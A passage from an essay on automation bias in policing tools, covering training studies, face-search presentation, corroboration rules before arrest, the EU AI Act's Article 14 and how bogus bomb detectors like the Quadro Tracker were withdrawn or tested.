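One way to teach people that an aid can fail is to let it fail during training. In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings, but they also had two other small tasks.

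The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenters made sure they noticed, while it worked perfectly for the rest. In the 100-minute session that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

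| Error | Trained with misses | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the tenth fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the thirteenth fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Training in which the aid missed faults greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid failed. Students who had only been warned caught up after that, presumably because they had now seen a failure for themselves. But the training did not reduce commission errors: about three-quarters of the students who had learned that the alarm could miss a fault still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

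The students who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally checked less on the first nine faults, looking at 49 percent of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89 percent for those who caught the mistake. Yet about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that instead gave students wrong diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system any more closely when the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. A face search leads to a wrongful arrest when the operator accepts a stranger as the match. Operators therefore need to practise on lists where the top candidate is a convincing lookalike. Practice on lists that leave out the right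 person may not prepare them.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affected users more strongly than its successes did, which is encouraging for this kind of training. They also found that people follow wrong advice in three ways. They check too little, discount the contrary evidence they see, or look at it without taking it in. Training people to check more should help mainly with the first.

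In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the 2008 results if "prevented" means eliminated. The students also took their test on the same day as the training, whereas a police operator might use good software for months before it makes a serious mistake, and the lesson could fade by then.

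Airports keep testing screeners on the job. Their X-ray software sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they spotted it. A police force could similarly mix searches with known answers into an operator's normal work. Operators would get feedback that real cases rarely provide, and the force would learn how often operators are wrong.

### What operators see, and when they see it

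Another approach is to remove the information that misleads people. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recommends that face-search systems hide the confidence scores, shuffle the candidates and leave out biographical details such as criminal records. Some fingerprint specialists have proposed the same for their candidate lists.

The evidence is strongest for hiding the criminal record, because seeing it made volunteers much more likely to choose an innocent man. A high score did not have this effect, so hiding the scores would probably not have changed whom they accused. Hiding them might still matter on a real system, where scores vary more.

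The reason for shuffling candidate lists is the experiment in which examiners looked hardest at whichever fingerprint was at the top. That experiment showed that position affects examiners, but not that shuffled lists produce fewer errors overall. Suppose an operator has time to examine only the first five of 20 candidates properly, and that when the right person is on the list, the software ranks him in the first five 90 percent of the time. The operator would then properly examine the right person in 90 percent of those searches with the original order, but in only 25 percent with a shuffled list. Shuffling is sensible only if the list is short enough for the operator to examine everyone on it properly.

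Stewart and Kukucka borrow another idea from police line-ups: adding faces to the candidate list that cannot be the culprit's, such as those of similar-looking people who died before the crime. The police know that some people in a line-up are innocent, so a witness who picks one of them has plainly made a mistake. A normal candidate list has no such check, so an operator can pick the wrong person without anybody noticing. If a tenth of the faces belonged to people known to be innocent, a supervisor could see how often operators chose them.

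Operators could also record their own judgement before they see the computer's recommendation. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose substitute ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide alone first, some had to wait for the advice and others had to ask for it. Taken together, these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice and an explanation straight away, but they liked the system less.

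Deciding first can make people reject good advice too. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI system. Those who had to enter a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. If the program is accurate, this could do more harm than good. Some police officers already tend to accept only advice that fits their own view, and writing down an answer first might make that habit worse.

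In face and fingerprint work, the main benefit may be the record of what the examiner saw before making the comparison. Bradford Ulery and colleagues reported in 2015 that when fingerprint examiners declared a match, they had nearly always seen the suspect's print and then changed the details they had marked on the crime-scene print. Many of these changes may have been improvements. But in the Mayfield case, the FBI's examiners found details in the Madrid print that only Mayfield's print contained, and a dated record of what they had seen beforehand would have exposed this. A second examiner could then judge the print without knowing the first one's conclusion.

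### Corroboration before an arrest

Because operators will sometimes choose the wrong face, police can also require other evidence before an arrest. In June 2024, Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit by agreeing that officers would not arrest people on a face recognition result alone. The settlement also bars arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up, the combination that led to Williams's arrest. Maryland passed a law the same year that bars using a face recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

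The ban on the line-up shortcut is important because a witness may pick a lookalike for the same reason the software did. Suppose operators pass on 100 candidates, 50 of whom are guilty, and witnesses pick 80 percent of the guilty and 60 percent of the innocent lookalikes. If the police arrest everyone the witnesses pick, they will arrest 40 guilty and 30 innocent people. Suppose instead that the police need evidence unrelated to the suspect's face, such as stolen goods or a phone record placing him at the scene, and find it for 60 percent of the guilty and 2 percent of the innocent. They will arrest 30 guilty people and one innocent person.

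In this example, the stricter rule lets ten more guilty people go, at least for a while, and spares 29 innocent ones. The numbers are invented, and nobody has published a controlled comparison of wrongful arrests with and without such a rule. But the argument is more robust than the case for training or shuffling because it doesn't require operators to become less biased. The rule can still fail if officers treat weak evidence as corroboration, or leave the face search out of their reports so that nobody knows the rule applies.

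### Does a human overseer make a bad tool acceptable?

Many laws and policies allow government agencies to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. POST, the British Parliament's science office, cites a typical recommendation from 2020, in which the National Physical Laboratory advised that people should make the decisions when police deploy live face recognition.

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require human oversight in 2022 and found two flaws. First, people generally cannot do what the policies ask. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Second, the promise of oversight lets an agency adopt a faulty tool without fixing it or showing that it works. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

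Green therefore proposes to put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. This justification would need public review and approval before the agency could start using the algorithm.

Green's critics can answer that human oversight catches some errors, even if it misses many. Staff at the American child-welfare hotline overruled many of the wrong scores, and operators in London rejected over a third of the live alerts that observers analysed. Without these people, every error would get through. The critics can add that institutions fail too. Thailand's government ordered a proper test of the army's detectors, published the result and still let the army keep them.

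Much of this disagreement depends on whether oversight changes how much an agency uses the tool. Suppose a program produces 100 wrong matches a year and its operators catch 40. If the police would have used it as much anyway, the operators prevent 40 mistakes. If the police run three times as many searches because they believe the operators make it safe, the program produces 300 wrong matches. At the same catch rate, 180 get through, compared with 100 at the old level with no operators. Green's argument is persuasive where oversight replaces testing, but much weaker where a force has tested the software and its operators together.

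For the GT200, human oversight was never a safeguard, because the soldier holding it was both the overseer and the source of its readings.

### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The article applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many police uses, such as remote face recognition. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it so that the people overseeing it can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, and can disregard or reverse its output (European Commission, *Article 14*).

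Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is a duty to enable awareness of automation bias, not to prevent it. The duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where workload, incentives and management affect it. That organisation does have to assign competent people to oversight. A regulator would find the awareness duty difficult to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system often requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being prepared should refer to the current state of research.

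The spacecraft experiment suggests that awareness may do little to reduce over-trust, since a warning alone left most students unprepared for the aid's first failure. Warning people about their own bias is slightly different from warning them about a machine's failures, but there is little reason to expect it to work much better.

Article 14 has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification, which covers face searches. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because pairs in the cockpit experiments made as many errors as individuals. But the rule does not apply to police, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so the people most likely to arrest someone on a wrong match may be exempt.

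None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including those in policing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, so a face-search system that a police force installs before December 2027 may not have to meet Article 14 for more than two and a half years after the rules begin. The same regulation no longer requires organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support that understanding.

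The list of high-risk uses also includes AI polygraphs for the police, where national law permits them. Green would probably see this as an example of the problem, since an overseer cannot make a lie test more accurate. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and how strictly regulators interpret that requirement will matter more for a polygraph than anything in Article 14. A dowsing rod falls outside the Act because it contains no AI.

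### How the Quadro Tracker disappeared

A tool with no value is better withdrawn than used more vigilantly. In the earlier checkpoint example, soldiers who chose cars by eye found five of ten bombs, while those who followed the antenna found two. Soldiers trained to follow the antenna only half the time would find three or four. They would do best by ignoring it completely, which leaves no reason to carry it.

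The United States quickly got rid of one such device, the Quadro Tracker. It was a plastic handle with a swinging antenna, connected to a box that held a "locator card" for the target. Its inventor, a former car salesman in South Carolina, had been trying to find lost golf balls. Between 1993 and 1996, his company sold about 1,000 of them to American police departments and schools for $400 to $8,000 each. The most expensive model could supposedly track down a person from a photograph.

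In 1995 Ron Kelly, an FBI agent in Texas, heard about the Quadro Tracker, put one through the X-ray machine at the local courthouse and found that it was hollow. The FBI's laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories confirmed that it contained no working electronics. In January 1996 a federal judge barred the manufacturer from selling the tracker, or similar devices under another name, by post or courier. The FBI sent an alert to police agencies nationwide, calling the tracker a fraud and telling them to stop using it as a basis for probable cause.

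These actions stopped sales within months and made it clear to users that readings from the devices they already owned had no legal value. They did not depend on punishing anyone. A jury acquitted three of the company's executives of fraud a year later, after sales had ended. British juries convicted the sellers of the ADE 651 and the GT200, but Iraqi and Thai forces were still using those devices at the time of the trials.

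Still, the American success was incomplete. Officials in one Texas school district said they would keep their tracker because it might deter pupils from bringing drugs. The injunction also could not bind companies unconnected to the case. When Sandia later examined the MOLE, the GT200's British predecessor, it found the device physically almost identical to the Quadro Tracker.

### Why Thailand's ban failed

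Thailand had better evidence than the FBI, but its 2010 ban applied only to new purchases. The Washington Times (2012) reports that about a dozen agencies had already bought 1,576 GT200s and similar Alpha 6 detectors for $30 million, so the ban changed very little.

That left the decision to stop with the people who had bought the detectors. Veera Prateepchaikul, a former editor of the Bangkok Post, wrote that an admission by the military might invite an unwanted investigation into suspected corruption. The soldiers who had to use the detectors had much less reason to defend them. According to The Washington Times, a leaked American embassy report from February 2010 said that bomb squads in the south "never thought it worked, but they were ordered to use it". A rule that let the squads refuse to use the detectors might have ended their use sooner than another test would have.

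### Limits on roadside drug tests

Colour-change drug tests have some value, so the aim is usually to restrict what police and prosecutors do with a positive result. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2024 that false positives from these tests lead to about 30,000 wrongful arrests a year in the United States.

In 2015, after the wrongful convictions in Houston came to light, the district attorney changed policy so that prosecutors would generally wait for a laboratory result before accepting a guilty plea. In 2017 the city's police stopped using the kits altogether. The danger to innocent defendants had been public knowledge for a year, but the police gave officers' safety as the reason, because opening a bag of powder might expose an officer to fentanyl.

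Courts can also suspend the use of a tool. In 2021 a Massachusetts judge temporarily stopped the state's prisons from relying on a colour-change test for synthetic cannabis, which had given false positives on letters from prisoners' lawyers.

State legislators can limit these tests at the plea or at the arrest. A rule about pleas prevents false convictions, but someone who cannot afford bail may still spend weeks in jail waiting for the laboratory result. A rule that forbids arrest on a colour change alone prevents that as well. Some people who really had drugs will then leave before the result arrives, but this is a modest loss in a possession case if the police know who they are. This stricter rule would also require an adequately funded laboratory, because long waits were one of the reasons people pleaded guilty.

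### What the successful cases share

In the successful cases, someone who had not bought the tool had power over the people using it. A judge and the FBI stopped the Quadro Tracker, a district attorney restricted Houston's drug tests, and a judge stopped Massachusetts prisons from using theirs. Unlike Thailand's purchasing ban, these decisions also affected tests and devices that officers already had. They also made the tools less useful to the agencies. A police department has little reason to carry a detector whose readings cannot justify a search, or to rely on a drug test that cannot produce a quick plea, even if some of its officers still believe in them.

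An order to withdraw a tool is less effective when nobody makes sure it reaches the people using the tool, as happened with Iraq's ban on the ADE 651. Someone has to collect the devices, count them and give the soldiers another way to search.

These are only a few cases, and they differ in other ways. American police had paid relatively little for the Quadro Tracker and were not fighting an insurgency, and no general had staked a career on the device. The United Nations peacekeepers in Lebanon gave up the ADE 651 without outside pressure, but they owned only four. An institution can probably abandon a tool much more easily before it has bought hundreds of them, which is the main argument for testing before buying.

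### A minimum test before purchase

An acceptance test for a detector can simply copy the Mexican physicists' double-blind procedure, including the coin tosses, separate teams and first round in plain view. Someone with no stake in the sale should run it, using devices taken at random from the delivered batch so that nobody can later say the tested ones were fakes. Ordinary trained users should operate the devices.

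Before the blind trials, the operators should confirm in writing that they are fit to search and that the room and the sample are suitable, which makes it harder to blame a poor result on tiredness. Everyone should also agree in advance on the number of trials and the pass mark, and nobody should tell the operators their score until the end.

The number of trials depends on how easily a useless device could pass by luck. If a device is right with probability p on each of n independent trials, its chance of reaching a pass mark of k is

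P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The buyer wants this chance to be low for a device that guesses and high for one that is right 80 percent of the time.

| Task on each trial | Trials | Pass mark | Chance that a useless device passes | Chance that an 80% device fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the sample in one of four boxes | 9 | 5 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
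| Find the sample in one of four boxes | 20 | 12 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Decide whether one box holds a sample | 28 | 19 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Decide whether one box holds a sample | 50 | 34 | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Nine trials with four boxes keep both risks below 5 percent, and 20 trials make a mistake very unlikely. By the 20-trial standard, the MOLE and the GT200 each needed 12 correct answers, but the MOLE got 6 and the GT200 got 4. A yes-or-no test with a single box needs at least 28 trials to meet the same 5 percent limits, because guessing is right half the time.

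The yes-or-no test, which uses a single box each time, is still better for a checkpoint detector. In a four-box test, the operator knows that one box holds the sample, so the test cannot measure false alarms on harmless cars. In the single-box test, testers should leave about half the boxes empty, in random order, and report missed samples and false alarms separately, because a device with a respectable overall score could still miss too many bombs.

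The pass mark has to be fixed beforehand because sellers will want another try. A useless device has a 4.4 percent chance of passing the 28-trial test once, but more than a one-in-three chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. If the buyer allows a repeat, it should count all the results together and publish them so that the next buyer learns of the failures.

Passing the test would show only that the device isn't useless. At the checkpoint with 1,000 cars a day, a detector that correctly identified 80 percent of bombs and 80 percent of harmless cars would stop about 200 cars a day, nearly all of them harmless. It would catch four bombs in five, while an antenna that pointed at one car in five at random would lead to about as many searches and catch only one bomb in five. The buyer should then compare the device with a trained dog, or with soldiers who choose the same number of cars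 by eye.

Software such as face search needs a larger test that includes the operators, poor photographs and people who are not in the database.
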